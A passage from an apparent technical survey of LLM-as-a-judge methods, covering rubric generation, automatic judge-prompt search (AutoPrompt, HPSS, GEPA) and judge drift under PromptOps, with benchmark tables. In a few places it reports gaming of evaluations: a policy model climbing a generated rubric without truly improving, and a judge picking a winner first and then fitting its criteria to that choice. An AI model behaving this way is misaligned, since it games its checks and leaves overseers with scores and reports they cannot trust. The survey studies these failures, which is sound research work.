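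This is probably because a model that overlooks the impossible request in its first rubric will also overlook it in the next 31. Refinement has the same problem if the model sees only the instruction and its own draft. In self-monitoring terms, this is control without monitoring, because the model rewrites its criteria without evidence about which verdicts were wrong.

More human criteria did help. Gemini 3 Flash was right on 75.4% of pairs with two randomly chosen human criteria per question and 85.3% with eight. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 64.5% to 72.7%. Even two human criteria were much better than a full generated rubric, which had about 15 criteria on average with the method used here. But each extra human criterion adds a person's knowledge as well as more for the judge to check, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of computation.

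Refinement can work when it uses evidence about how answers score. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, start by collecting answers to the question from a strong model and a weak one. For each criterion $c$, they calculate an edge:

$$e(c) = \text{pass rate of strong answers} - \text{pass rate of weak answers}$$

If four of five strong answers pass and one of three weak answers does, the edge is 0.80 − 0.33 = 0.47. The procedure is:

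1. A model drafts five rubrics, and the one with the highest average edge becomes the starting point.
2. The model adds useful criteria from the other drafts and any requirements in the question that the rubric doesn't cover.
3. It writes bad answers that the rubric might overlook, and a separate reviewer, who doesn't see the rubric, lists their defects. These become new criteria. The model does the same with omissions in an answer written to satisfy the whole rubric.
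4. It deletes criteria with an edge below −0.10 and criteria that an evasive answer could meet.

On benchmarks with expert rubrics, including HealthBench and PRBench, the method's rankings of answers agreed with the experts' rankings 9% more closely than the best competing method's did. A second round of additions and deletions improved agreement further. The method assumes that the stronger model usually gives the better answer, which is reasonable on average but would fail on the database question if the stronger model were the one that claimed to handle everything.

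### Errors that remain with human criteria

Even with the human criteria, most judges chose the wrong answer in 15% to 18% of pairs. Zhang and colleagues found that judges often identify an answer's failure to meet a criterion but don't act on it. In one case, the criteria required a complete replacement for a piece of code. The judge wrote that answer B didn't provide one, but chose B anyway for its better explanation.

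In another case, the user wanted a screenplay about a real NFL quarterback. Both answers failed that requirement, so the judge counted how many criteria each answer met, weighting them all equally. Sometimes both answers meet every criterion, and the judge has to add a consideration of its own, as it did when comparing two answers with advice on hydration.

To separate bad criteria from bad judging, the researchers had two people judge 100 of the pairs with each kind of rubric:

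| Who judged | With human criteria | With generated criteria |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92% | 61% |
| Gemini | 83% | 54% |

Replacing the generated criteria with human ones improved accuracy by about 30 points, whether Gemini or a person did the judging, while replacing Gemini with a person improved it by seven to nine points. The sample is small, but the difference is large enough to show that, on this benchmark, poor criteria cause many more errors than applying the criteria poorly.

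### How far the gap can be trusted

The choice of pairs probably enlarges the gap. One of the filters selects pairs on which AI judges reason badly, which puts a judge's own criteria at a disadvantage. Ordinary benchmarks leave no room for a gain of 27 points. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-OSS-120B averaged 87.0% on three of them with no rubric and 78.5% with its own criteria, so writing criteria made it worse.

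Sun and colleagues also repeated part of the RubricBench experiment, and their results raise doubts about whether self-written criteria help even on that benchmark. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 56.1% without a rubric to 51.8% with its own criteria, whereas Zhang and colleagues had found a rise from 40.2% to 46.7%. The two teams used nearly identical prompts for judging without a rubric, so the 16-point difference between their no-rubric scores is hard to explain. Human criteria still had a large advantage in the repeat, where GPT-OSS-120B scored 59.0% with its own criteria and 83.1% with the human ones.

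A deeper problem is that the human criteria and the labels may share a standard that nobody could work out from the instruction. The safety pairs, 7% of the benchmark, suggest that this happens. On these, Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the labels 91.3% of the time with the human criteria and 25.3% with its own. The second figure is well below chance, so with its own criteria the model usually picked the answer labelled as worse.

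In a published example, the instruction asks for inappropriate content about a real celebrity. The human criteria require a refusal, while the generated criteria check that the answer supplies the requested details. When an assistant should refuse depends partly on policy, and the human criteria give the judge that policy. Part of the gap therefore comes from knowing what the labellers wanted rather than from greater skill at writing criteria. This information is still valuable because developers have their own policies, which a judge can't infer.

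*Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) compares generated and expert rubrics without using preference labels. The researchers altered answers to HealthBench questions to raise or lower their scores on one rubric, then checked whether their scores on the other rubric moved the same way. Lowering an answer's score on one rubric also lowered it on the other, but raising it on one did not reliably raise it on the other. The generated rubrics came from recent models, including Claude Opus 5, so the problem isn't limited to the older judges in RubricBench. This is a particular concern in training, because a policy model could keep improving on a generated rubric without improving by the experts' standard.

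### Attempts to close the gap

Several methods try to produce better criteria without paying an expert to write them for every question. They use other sources, such as people's past choices, expert rubrics for similar questions, or good human writing.

**Learning from past choices.** Sun and colleagues built a bank of 1,024 reusable criteria from about 36,600 pairs of answers with known preferences. A model saw the preferred and the rejected answer and proposed criteria that separated them, instead of describing a good answer in general. For a new question $x$, a small network selects suitable criteria, and the judge compares the two answers on each one. The result is a weighted sum:

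$$F = \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\, w_i\, z_i$$

Here $\alpha_i(x)$ is how relevant criterion $i$ is to the question, $w_i$ is its general importance, and $z_i$ is positive if the first answer does better on it and negative if the second does. The first answer wins if $F$ is positive. Training adjusts the relevance network and the weights so that the preferred answer wins by a clear margin. After each round, the system looks for pairs it still gets wrong or barely gets right, writes new inferior answers that are hard to tell from the good ones, and adds criteria to separate them. The name comes from support vector machines, a method in which the hardest cases determine the boundary between two classes.

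With six criteria per question from this bank, GPT-OSS-120B scored 82.8% on RubricBench, almost the same as its 83.1% with human criteria. But the two kinds of criteria led to different verdicts on correctness in 26.8% of pairs, and each was right in about half of those, so the method didn't reproduce the annotators' criteria.

It may instead have learned regularities in how such pairs are made. The training pairs come from HelpSteer3, which is also a source for RubricBench. Sun and colleagues removed training examples that overlapped with the test, but this doesn't remove labelling habits that the two sets share. With a single criterion per question, the method still reached 81.5%. Criteria about code accounted for only 32 of 45,693 selections, although nearly a quarter of the pairs are about code and the method judged 83.4% of those correctly. A general rule against adding things the user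 didn't ask for could score well on pairs where the worse answer is often longer. On the three ordinary benchmarks, the method averaged 87.2%, compared with 87.0% for the same judge without a rubric. A better test would use new difficult pairs from sources not used in training.

Dhole and Agichtein (2026), in *RubricRAG*, looked up the 20 most similar health questions in a collection with physicians' criteria and showed those criteria to the model before it wrote new ones. Scores from the resulting rubrics correlated with scores from physicians' rubrics at 0.545, up from 0.426 when the model saw no examples. Twenty random examples raised the correlation only to 0.466, so most of the gain came from choosing relevant ones. The rubrics missed 41.2% of physicians' criteria, down from 56.4%, but they also contained more repeated criteria, which gives extra weight to whatever those criteria reward.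 The method needs a collection of expert rubrics in the same field, and Dhole and Agichtein didn't test it on RubricBench.

A judge trained only on whether it picked the right winner can choose a winner first and then fit the criteria to it. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports this behavior in a small judge. Training on final verdicts raised the judge's accuracy from 72.8% to 74.9%, but lowered its accuracy on individual criteria from 58.6% to 54.3%.

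STEP-GRM adds two training signals. A second model judges the answers on one criterion at a time, without being shown the overall verdict, and the judge is rewarded for agreeing with that model. Reference rubrics, available to the judge only during training, guide its choice of criteria. Compared with training on final verdicts alone, STEP-GRM raised accuracy on individual criteria from 54.3% to 65.8%, and a measure of how well the judge's criteria matched human feedback from 27.4 to 35.3. Accuracy on final verdicts rose less, from 74.9% to 76.7%.

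The reference rubrics are described in one of the training prompts as "expert-provided", but a larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, wrote the evaluations in the training data. The experiment is therefore better evidence for supervising each step than for the value of expert criteria. The method addresses one of the faults found in RubricBench, verdicts that don't follow from the criteria, but the experiment doesn't include RubricBench.

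Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, removed a section from good academic papers, had models write a replacement of similar length, and compared it with the original. A standard generated rubric scored the model's version higher every time. The rubric listed all the paper's claims and results, so sections that crammed in the whole paper scored well and human authors lost points for leaving things out.

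The researchers then optimised the prompt that generates the rubrics. In each round, they gave another model the difference between the average scores of the human and AI sections, and examples where the rubric had failed. The model then rewrote the prompt to favour the human sections for reasons of quality. On held-out papers, the difference went from −4.2 to +2.76, so the human sections now scored higher.

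A rubric could achieve this by detecting signs of machine writing instead of judging quality. To check, Li and colleagues applied the learned rubrics to human papers of different quality. Human sections outscored GPT-5.6's by 1.39 points for the best papers and 0.37 for the weakest, as one would expect if the rubrics at least partly measure quality. However, the optimisation used only eight papers for training and five for validation.

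The researchers also used the rubrics to train Qwen3.5-27B. In a blind comparison on their own papers, they preferred the trained model's sections to the original model's by 16 to 2. The same approach worked for stories, with a preference of 19 to 1, but did little for Wikipedia articles, where the score rose only from 2.7 to 4.0 on a scale where human writing scores 10. The judge used in training may have been too weak to recognise good articles.

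Even these rubrics become unreliable once a model trains on them. After the first round of training on paper sections, the model's score on the training rubrics rose from 8.1 to 11.0, above the human level of 10. On new rubrics optimised to find the trained model's remaining faults, the score fell from 10.4 before training to 7.0 after it. Training on both sets of rubrics brought that score back to 10.4.

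## Automatic search for a judge prompt: AutoPrompt, HPSS and GEPA

When people have already labelled some examples, a program can look for a good evaluation prompt by trial and error. It proposes prompts, runs the judge with each one on the labelled examples, and keeps the prompt whose verdicts agree best with the labels. If $J(x, p)$ is the judge's verdict on item $x$ with prompt $p$, and $y$ is the human label, the search looks for

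$$p^* = \arg\max_p \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[J(x_i, p) = y_i\right] \quad \text{with at most } B \text{ calls to the judge}$$

The sum counts the development examples on which judge and human agree. When the labels are scores, a correlation usually replaces the count.

Testing a prompt takes one call per example, so the budget $B$ limits how many prompts a search can fully test. With 200 examples and 10,000 calls, it can fully test only 50 of the endless possible prompts. Search methods therefore differ mainly in how they decide what to try next.

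### Letting the model write its own instructions

In G-Eval, which Yang Liu and colleagues published in 2023, the judge first writes its own steps for evaluating a quality such as coherence, then follows them. G-Eval uses no labels, so it isn't a search, but it is a baseline for most later methods.

AutoCalibrate, which Liu, Yang and colleagues introduced in *Calibrating LLM-Based Evaluator* (2023), uses expert labels to find scoring criteria. It gives GPT-4 a few random texts with experts' scores and asks it to infer criteria that would explain the scores. Repeating this with other samples produces a varied pool of criteria sets. AutoCalibrate tests each set on the labelled examples and keeps those that make the judge's scores correlate best with the experts'. It then shows GPT-4 cases where the judge and the experts disagreed strongly, and asks it to revise the criteria to correct these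 errors. The final criteria are the best set from either round.

Liu and colleagues tested G-Eval and AutoCalibrate on SummEval, a collection of 1,600 machine-written summaries that people rated for four qualities. GPT-4's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.493 with a plain prompt, 0.514 with G-Eval and 0.529 with AutoCalibrate. On NewsRoom, another set of summaries, AutoCalibrate raised the correlation from 0.578 to 0.638. The plain prompt had no criteria, so these gains show that criteria learned from labels are better than none, but not that they are better than an expert's.

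G-Eval averages 20 answers per summary where the plain prompt uses one, so its small gain may not come from the self-written steps. *HPSS* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2025) tested self-written steps with a single answer per item, and the steps made almost no difference.

### AutoPrompt: writing the difficult cases

Labelled examples help a search only if some of them are difficult, and in real data most are not. Few film reviews, for instance, come close to the line between a hint and a spoiler. AutoPrompt, the tool that Levi, Brosh and Friedmann (2024) describe in *Intent-based Prompt Calibration*, therefore generates its own borderline cases:

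1. The user supplies a short task description and a rough prompt, such as "Does this movie review contain a spoiler? answer Yes or No".
2. A model writes a few varied cases that the current prompt is likely to get wrong, with about as many for each answer.
3. A person labels the cases, or another model does.
4. The judge runs the current prompt on the cases, and a model sorts the mistakes into groups and describes each group briefly.
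5. Another model reads the recent prompts, their scores and the description of the mistakes, and writes a new prompt.
6. The loop goes back to step 2 and aims new cases at the new prompt's weaknesses. It stops when the scores no longer improve or the budget runs out.

For the help-desk judge, step 2 might produce an answer that solves the problem but blames the customer for it. The user has to decide whether that answer passes, and the decision shapes the next prompt. This process accommodates the criteria drift that Shankar and colleagues observed, because users work out how they want awkward cases judged before the prompt is final.

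Levi and colleagues tested AutoPrompt on three yes/no tasks with film reviews: detecting spoilers, positive sentiment, and content that calls for parental guidance. It was more accurate than two earlier methods on all three tasks. One of those methods, OPRO, shows a model the earlier prompts with their scores and asks for a better one. On the spoiler task, OPRO did little more than rephrase the original question.

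The researchers also removed parts of AutoPrompt to see how much each contributed to accuracy on spoilers:

| Version | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 88.4% | 72.6% |
| Without new cases in each round | 87.3% | 67.0% |
| Without any synthetic cases | 83.3% | 62.6% |
| Without the analysis of mistakes | 77.8% | 64.3% |

The analysis of mistakes contributed 8 to 11 points, and the synthetic cases contributed 5 to 10. Unlike a list of scores, the analysis shows the rewriting model what to change in a prompt, not just that the prompt is bad.

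However, the test reviews were labelled by GPT-4 Turbo rather than by people, using a long, detailed prompt that stood in for a user's preferences. The search only had to recover a written rule that a language model could already follow. Human labels are less consistent, and there may be no short text that accounts for them, so the experiment is only indirect evidence of how well a prompt found this way would agree with people.

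AutoPrompt can also tune a judge and then use it to improve a prompt for writing. When it does this, it concentrates on the top two scores of a five-point scale, because real examples of excellent work are rare and the judge needs to tell good from excellent. The average score rose from 4.40 with the original prompt to 4.80 for enthusiastic film reviews, and from 4.28 to 4.92 for sarcastic but positive ones. OPRO's prompts did slightly worse than the originals on both tasks. The final scores came from the detailed prompt, not the tuned judge, so the gain doesn't come only from exploiting the tuned judge's flaws. Other researchers have since used AutoPrompt to write the reward prompt for training a model.

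### HPSS: searching over the parts of a prompt

HPSS doesn't write new instructions freely. It assembles prompts from a fixed menu, which Wen and colleagues collected from earlier work on judges:

| Part | Options |
|---|---|
| Scale | 1–3, 1–5, 1–10, 1–50 or 1–100 |
| Examples with human scores | 0, 3, 5 or 10 |
| Criteria | None, written by people, or written by the judge |
| Reference answer | None, written by the judge beforehand, or written along with the verdict |
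| Explanation | None, before the score, or after it |
| Self-written evaluation steps, as in G-Eval | No or yes |
| Self-written criteria for each item | No or yes |
| Order of task, rules and text to grade | Six possible orders |

This gives 12,960 combinations, and the search tests 71 of them:

1. It starts with the MT-Bench prompt for scoring single answers and changes one part at a time. With the original, this takes 21 tests.
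2. For each option, it estimates an advantage, which is how much better the judge did with that option than with the average option for the same part.
3. It keeps the five best prompts and makes new versions of each. Usually it changes one part.
4. About one time in five, it instead jumps to the untested combination with the highest total advantage. This lets the search leave a group of similar prompts that no single change can improve.
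5. It updates the advantages as results come in. After 71 tests, it returns the prompt with the highest correlation on the development set.

When the search changes one part in step 3, it picks the change at random but favours those with a high value of

$$V = A_{\text{new}} - A_{\text{old}} + \lambda \sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{M}}$$

Here $A_{\text{new}}$ and $A_{\text{old}}$ are the advantages of the new option and the one it replaces, $t$ is the number of steps so far, and $M$ is the number of times the new option has already appeared. The last term gives a bonus to options the search has rarely tried, since their first test may have been unlucky, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus.

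Wen and colleagues used half of each dataset for the search and the other half for testing. These are GPT-4o-mini's correlations with human scores on the test halves:

| Prompt | Summaries | Chat | Hotel texts | Restaurant texts | Stories | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.432 | 0.562 | 0.346 | 0.335 | 0.464 | 0.428 |
| G-Eval, 20 answers per item | 0.470 | 0.615 | 0.354 | 0.367 | 0.484 | 0.458 |
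| Best hand-designed prompt, with examples and 20 answers per item | 0.532 | 0.660 | 0.402 | 0.347 | 0.555 | 0.499 |
| OPRO | 0.512 | 0.695 | 0.374 | 0.353 | 0.506 | 0.488 |
| HPSS | 0.564 | 0.740 | 0.431 | 0.405 | 0.545 | 0.537 |

Across GPT-4o-mini and a smaller judge, Qwen2.5-14B, HPSS improved on the MT-Bench prompt by an average of 29.4%. That prompt is a weak baseline here because it was written for grading chatbots in general. Against the best hand-designed prompt, HPSS raises GPT-4o-mini's average correlation only from 0.499 to 0.537. The gain is still useful because HPSS needs one answer per item, while the hand-designed prompt needs 20. On stories, the hand-designed prompt was slightly better until HPSS also averaged 20 answers, which raised its correlation to 0.578.

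Gains were smaller when the judge compared two answers. On three sets of pairs, Qwen2.5-14B was right 72.5% of the time on average with the MT-Bench prompt, 76.7% with the best hand-designed prompt and 80.5% with HPSS. Most of the gain over the MT-Bench prompt came from LLMBar, a set that includes deliberately misleading answers. On MT-Bench's own pairs, accuracy rose only from 76.5% to 78.9%.

The advantages also show which parts of a prompt matter. The reference answer had by far the largest effect. Using no reference worked best, and having GPT-4o-mini write one along with its verdict lowered the correlation by about 0.13 compared with the average option. References helped in the *RAVEL* experiment, but those came mostly from professional writers. A 1–3 scale was too coarse. Human-written criteria were only slightly better than none, probably because a model can already apply terms like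 "fluent" and "coherent" without a definition. RubricBench's question-specific criteria helped more.

Most of these effects varied too much between datasets to support a general recipe, but the prompts transferred fairly well. One that HPSS found for judging the coherence of summaries raised Qwen2.5-14B's correlation on the coherence of stories from 0.459 to 0.516, compared with 0.538 for a prompt found by searching on the stories. A search for one quality on one dataset cost about $8 with GPT-4o-mini. The labels probably cost more, although about 100 per dataset were enough to beat the hand-designed prompts.

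### GEPA: learning from what happened in each case

HPSS learns only how well each prompt scored. GEPA, by Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, also uses the execution trace, meaning the text that the system produces as it works. For a judge, this would be its written reasoning. A feedback function adds the score and, where possible, an explanation, such as a person's reason for the correct label. The search works as follows:

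1. It divides the examples into a feedback set and a validation set, and scores a simple starting prompt on every validation example.
2. It picks a parent from the pool of prompts found so far.
3. It runs the parent on a small batch from the feedback set and records the traces and feedback.
4. A model reads these along with the prompt, works out which instructions led to the failures, and rewrites the prompt.
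5. The search runs the new prompt on the same batch. If it beats its parent, the search scores it on the whole validation set and adds it to the pool. Otherwise, the search discards it, having spent only a few calls on it.
6. When the budget runs out, the search returns the prompt with the best average on the validation set.

Step 2 keeps the search from concentrating too early on one prompt. Suppose prompt A is right on eight of ten validation examples, and prompt B is right on only six, including the two that A gets wrong. A search that always revises the current best prompt would abandon B and whatever in it solves those two examples. GEPA gives each prompt a point for every example on which no other prompt does better. A gets eight points and B gets six, so GEPA picks B as the parent with probability 6/14. GEPA would exclude a third prompt that is right only on examples that A also gets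 right.

The original paper tested GEPA on other tasks, including mathematics, answering questions using several documents, and following precise instructions. With the small model Qwen3 8B, GEPA beat GRPO training by 6% on average across six tasks and needed up to 35 times fewer runs. Most of these tasks have answers that a program can check, so the results provide little evidence of how well GEPA can match human judgment.

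Later work on such tasks also found a weakness in step 5. Chen, Wang and Chen (2026) point out in *AdaGEPA* that a revision can beat its parent on a small batch but not on the whole validation set. They replaced at most one example in each batch of three with one that targeted a known weakness of the parent, and average validation scores rose on six benchmarks. Filling the whole batch with difficult cases gave better prompts early on but did not reliably improve the final one.

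### Tests of GEPA on tasks closer to judging

Ringe (2026), *Classifying Interpretive Canons at the Sentence Level*, directly compared GEPA's prompts with prompts hand-written by an expert. Four models decided whether sentences in rulings of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court interpret a statute and, if so, whether they argue from its wording, context, history or purpose. This is close to judging because the model applies written criteria to a text, although the text comes from a court and not from another model. The models' average F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was between 70.4 and 79.2 across the hand-written and GEPA prompts, and GEPA's were not systematically better.

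The hand-written prompts used unusually careful definitions. For example, an interpretation must apply beyond the facts of the case and concern a specific provision. Search probably improves a rough prompt, like those AutoPrompt's film-review tests started from, more than one in which an expert has already settled such points.

Netflix tunes actual judges with a simpler method related to GEPA. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes tuning judges that check short texts about why a viewer might like a film or series. The benchmark had about 900 such texts labelled by people, who wrote down their reasons whenever they failed a text. In each round, a model revised the rubric based on the judge's mistakes. One version of the method used only wrong verdicts, while the other also used cases in which the judge rightly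 failed a text but gave a different reason from the human's.

The researchers tuned one judge for each of three criteria and repeated this on eight random splits of the data. On the first criterion, using reasons made the judge catch more bad texts but also reject more good ones. On the second, the original rubric already worked nearly as well as it could, and tuning with or without reasons gave equally good results. On the third, every revision based only on wrong verdicts made the judge much worse at catching bad texts, so the procedure returned roughly the original rubric. Adding the human reasons did improve this judge.

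A wrong verdict shows that the rubric failed on a case, but many changes to the rubric could fix it. A person's reason for the correct verdict narrows these down. Netflix also needs the judge's reasons to be right, because when the judge rejects a text, its explanation becomes the instruction for rewriting it. The company repeats the tuning as its catalogue changes, which creates further problems.

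### Image judges

Searches that learn from mistakes are harder with images, because the rewriting model needs to see many mistakes at once to find a general rule, but models become less reliable when reasoning about more than five to ten images. Describing each image in words saves space, but an ordinary description may omit the detail that matters, such as a hand having six fingers.

Pan, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-Level Prompt Optimization for Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, therefore optimise the judge prompt together with a second prompt that tells a model how to describe images. In each round, an inner loop tries several description prompts. For each, it rewrites the judge prompt from the resulting descriptions and measures how much the judge's errors fall. The outer loop then updates the judge prompt using the best descriptions. The judge itself still sees the images.

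The researchers tested this with three judges on four datasets. The largest gain was in detecting unsafe images with Llama 4 Maverick, where F1 rose from 0.65 to 0.89, compared with 0.72 for the best competing method. In the other 11 comparisons, the lead over the best competitor was 0 to 0.04. The test sets had only 100 to 200 images, so most of those leads are too small to mean much. Optimising the description prompt does seem to help. With Llama 4 Scout, the optimised prompt beat a fixed request for a detailed description on all four datasets, by 0.04 to 0.09.

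### Choosing which examples people label

All these searches need labels, and labels from experts are expensive. Zhen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM-as-a-Judge through Active-Sampling-based Prompt Optimization*, start with none and choose which examples people should label. In each round, the judge scores every unlabelled example at four settings of randomness and on five rephrasings. If its scores for an example vary a lot, the judge is uncertain about it. The program then picks a batch by maximising

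$$\lambda \sum_x w_x U(x) + (1 - \lambda) H$$

where $U(x)$ is the uncertainty about example $x$, $w_x$ is close to 1 for examples in the batch and 0 for the rest, and $H$ is high when the batch is spread evenly over different topics. Without $H$, the batch might consist of 20 versions of the same difficulty. People label the batch, one model compares the labels with the judge's scores, and another rewrites the prompt.

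Zhen and colleagues tested this on SummEval and on conversations from a health-coaching product that Samsung was developing. After five rounds, with 16% of the training examples labeled, the judge's error was about the same as with 32% to 50% labeled under random selection and a second selection method. The method reduces human labeling but takes more calls to the judge, because it scores each example nine times. The other methods narrowed the gap in later rounds.

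In some of the experiments, the error then began to rise again, regardless of how the program chose the examples. The researchers attribute this to overfitting and recommend stopping early. Their procedure also adopts each rewritten prompt without checking that it beats the previous one, so it can keep a revision that makes the prompt worse.

### Why the winning score is too high

Overfitting can occur even if no prompt contains anything specific to the development examples. Suppose that a search compares a starting prompt and 12 revisions on 50 examples, and that all 13 prompts are truly right 80% of the time. On average, each gets 40 examples right, but chance spreads their scores with a standard deviation of

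$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{50}} \approx 0.057$$

or 5.7 percentage points. If the prompts' errors were independent, the best of 13 scores would be about 1.67 standard deviations above the mean on average, so the winner would be expected to score about 89%. The search would seem to have gained nine points, although the 13 prompts are equally good.

The real effect is smaller because the prompts share the same examples, and usually the same model, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that every prompt gets the 35 easiest of the 50 examples right and the five hardest wrong, and has an even chance on each of the other ten. Every prompt is still right 80% of the time on average, but their scores can differ only on those ten examples. The winner's expected score is then about 85%.

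Even with shared examples, all 13 scores rise together if the 50 happen to be easier than usual. This doesn't change which prompt wins, but it makes the winner look better than it is.

The remedy is a held-out test set that isn't used to write or choose prompts. The luck that helped a prompt win doesn't carry over to new examples, so the winner's expected score on them is 80% again. The test set also has to be large enough, because with 50 examples the margin of error is about 11 points in either direction. If developers see a disappointing result and try another prompt, the test set becomes a second development set.

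Rewriting adds a further risk, because the model that revises the prompt sees the mistakes and can write rules that fit only those cases. Pan and colleagues tell their rewriting model not to copy real examples into the prompt. The risk is greatest with very few examples. In the main experiment of *Multi-Agent LLM Judge* (Cao, Driouich and colleagues, 2025), the loop tests each prompt on three examples and stops once the score is high enough. With yes/no verdicts, a judge that is right 80% of the time would get all three right about half the time.

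### Snowflake's failed searches

Standard search tools can also fail to find any improvement. Snowflake's *Eval-Guided Optimization of LLM Judges for the RAG Triad* describes attempts to improve three GPT-4o judges for systems that look up documents before answering. The company's engineers first tried two popular toolkits, DSPy and TextGrad, unmodified, and neither improved the judges. DSPy's optimisers added worked examples to the prompt, which didn't seem to help on new inputs. TextGrad has a model criticise the judge's results and revises the prompt accordingly, but the criticisms of different examples conflicted.

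TextGrad succeeded after the engineers narrowed its task. The judge of groundedness, which checks whether a source supports a statement, passed too many unsupported statements. From the benchmark's 11 datasets, the engineers picked one where this error was especially common, and had GPT-4o write a scoring function that penalised the error heavily. Using the whole benchmark or a random sample had not worked well. The engineers think the single dataset worked better because similar mistakes lead to consistent criticism.

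This differs from the active-selection method, which deliberately selects for variety because labels were scarce and each one had to add something new. Snowflake had plenty of labels but had difficulty getting a clear signal from them.

After 15 rounds, the optimiser had added two sentences to the prompt. One tells the judge to consider indirect evidence, and the other to give high scores only when the support is clear. On 11,000 held-out examples, these results followed:

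| Groundedness judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of passed statements that were truly supported | 62.4% | 78.3% |
| Share of supported statements that passed | 87.8% | 85.2% |
| Unsupported statements passed | 2,504 | 1,088 |
| Supported statements failed | 561 | 624 |

A general warning had a large effect here, unlike the warnings about order and length in the MT-Bench prompt. This may be because the judge could already recognise weak support but applied too low a standard, which an instruction can correct.

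The engineers targeted unsupported statements because of these same "before" percentages, so the held-out set probably influenced their choice of goal. An improvement this large on 11,000 examples is still convincing. The two other judges, which check the relevance of documents and of answers, gained only 2.4 and 3.5 points of F1. Those figures are less reliable because Snowflake usually reported final results on the entire dataset, including the examples it had used to optimise the prompt.

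## PromptOps: keeping a judge prompt accurate as the cases change

A prompt search usually ends when it finds a good prompt, but a deployed judge keeps receiving new cases, which may differ from those used in the search. In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) use the term "judge drift" for a fixed judge agreeing less with human scores because the cases have changed. For example, a help-desk judge tuned mostly on password questions may do badly once most customers ask about refunds.

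Drift of this kind can be large. *VERA* (Xu, Mohd Razak and colleagues, 2026) studied two judges that flag critical cases in an auditing task at Amazon. Without updates, the smaller judge caught 85.8% of critical cases in an earlier test set but only 65.7% in a later one, where critical cases made up a very different share of the total. After periodic fine-tuning on newly labelled cases, it caught only 57.6%, although its F1 rose from 58.8% to 64.0% because more of its alarms were correct. With VERA's own method, it caught 72.7%. Both methods change the model's weights, whereas PromptOps changes only the prompt.

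### Four decisions

PromptOps is a loop that compares the judge's scores with human scores and revises the prompt from time to time. It separates four decisions:

| Decision | Options tested |
|---|---|
| When to optimise | On a fixed schedule, or when recent errors are high |
| Which method to use | One of five methods, or two or three in sequence |
| Which cases to learn from | The most recent ones, or all cases so far |
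| What the new prompt is | The best candidate found, or the current prompt if none is better |

On the fixed schedule, the first update comes after 20 items. Each later gap is 1.5 times as long, rounded up to a whole number, so update $k$ comes at item

$$t_k = \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} \left\lceil 20 \times 1.5^{\,j} \right\rceil$$

The gaps are 20, 30, 45, 68, 102 and 152, so the updates come at items 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417. This schedule saves money once the prompt has settled, but a change late in the stream can go uncorrected for a long time.

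### Rubric synthesis and example selection

Two of the five methods are general prompt optimisers. GEPA rewrites a prompt based on what happened in individual cases, and SIMBA, from the DSPy toolkit, improves a small population of prompts by adding rules or worked examples.

In rubric synthesis, a model reads up to 21 scored cases (32 in the largest version) and proposes new rubrics. The method tests twelve of these and the current rubric on a batch of only 5, 16 or 32 cases, depending on the version, and keeps the one with the lowest error. This needs little computation, but with 13 rubrics and so few cases, luck may have a large effect on which one is kept.

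The other two methods leave the instructions alone and choose which scored cases to include in the prompt as worked examples, up to a maximum of 16. Testing every selection would be too expensive, since even 13 cases allow 8,192 of them. Simulated annealing starts with one selection and repeatedly changes it. It keeps any change that lowers the error. Under the standard rule, it also keeps a change that raises the error by $\Delta$ with probability

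$$P = e^{-\Delta/T}$$

where $T$, the temperature, falls during the search. At the starting temperature of 1.36, the search accepts a rise of 0.2 about 86% of the time. At a temperature of 0.05, it does so about 2% of the time. The search can therefore escape a mediocre selection early on and settle down later.

The alternative is a tree-structured Parzen estimator, which divides the selections tried so far into a better and a worse group and estimates how likely a new selection would be in each. It then tries one that is likely in the better group and unlikely in the worse. The small version tries nine selections, and the large one 32.

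### The test

The test data came from *FairBotBench* (2025), a set of 600 German and English conversations between shop chatbots and fictitious customers. Its makers generated neutral conversations and then wrote more problematic variants. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy* (Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues, 2026) explains that three people rated each chatbot answer from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). The PromptOps judges rated how biased each answer was, and their error was the mean absolute difference between their scores and the average human score.

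The judges were GPT-5.4-nano and Gemma 4. Each worked through streams of 500 turns, each a customer's message and the chatbot's answer. The baseline was the starting prompt, left unchanged. A model had written the prompt's evaluation steps from a one-sentence description of bias, as in G-Eval. Some of these steps are instructions to compare inputs and score each "relative to the others", although the judge sees only one answer at a time. Part of any improvement over the baseline may therefore be due to flaws in the starting prompt.

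Kleinkop and colleagues first tried 23 settings on ordinary streams, then ran six settings for each judge on streams in which the distribution of human scores changes abruptly after item 214. The change falls halfway between the prompt updates at items 163 and 265, so the judge scores 51 new cases with a prompt tuned on the old ones.

### Better before the shift, worse after it

In the Low-First streams, low-scoring answers come first. The table shows the percentage reduction in the judge's error when the updated prompt replaces the static one. Each figure is the median of three streams, and a negative figure means the updated prompt did worse.

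| Judge and method | Before the shift | Just after it | After the update at 265 | After the update at 417 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, medium rubric synthesis | 58.0 | −12.1 | 10.8 | 24.9 |
| GPT, GEPA | 52.8 | 1.1 | 16.5 | 16.3 |
| GPT, small Parzen search | 10.5 | 5.1 | 9.3 | 10.9 |
| GPT, GEPA then small Parzen search | 50.6 | 20.5 | 25.9 | 27.0 |
| Gemma, large rubric synthesis | 59.2 | −11.0 | 16.0 | 38.6 |
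| Gemma, medium SIMBA | 58.7 | 31.3 | 45.8 | 51.0 |
| Gemma, large Parzen search | 39.7 | 39.5 | 33.8 | 32.1 |

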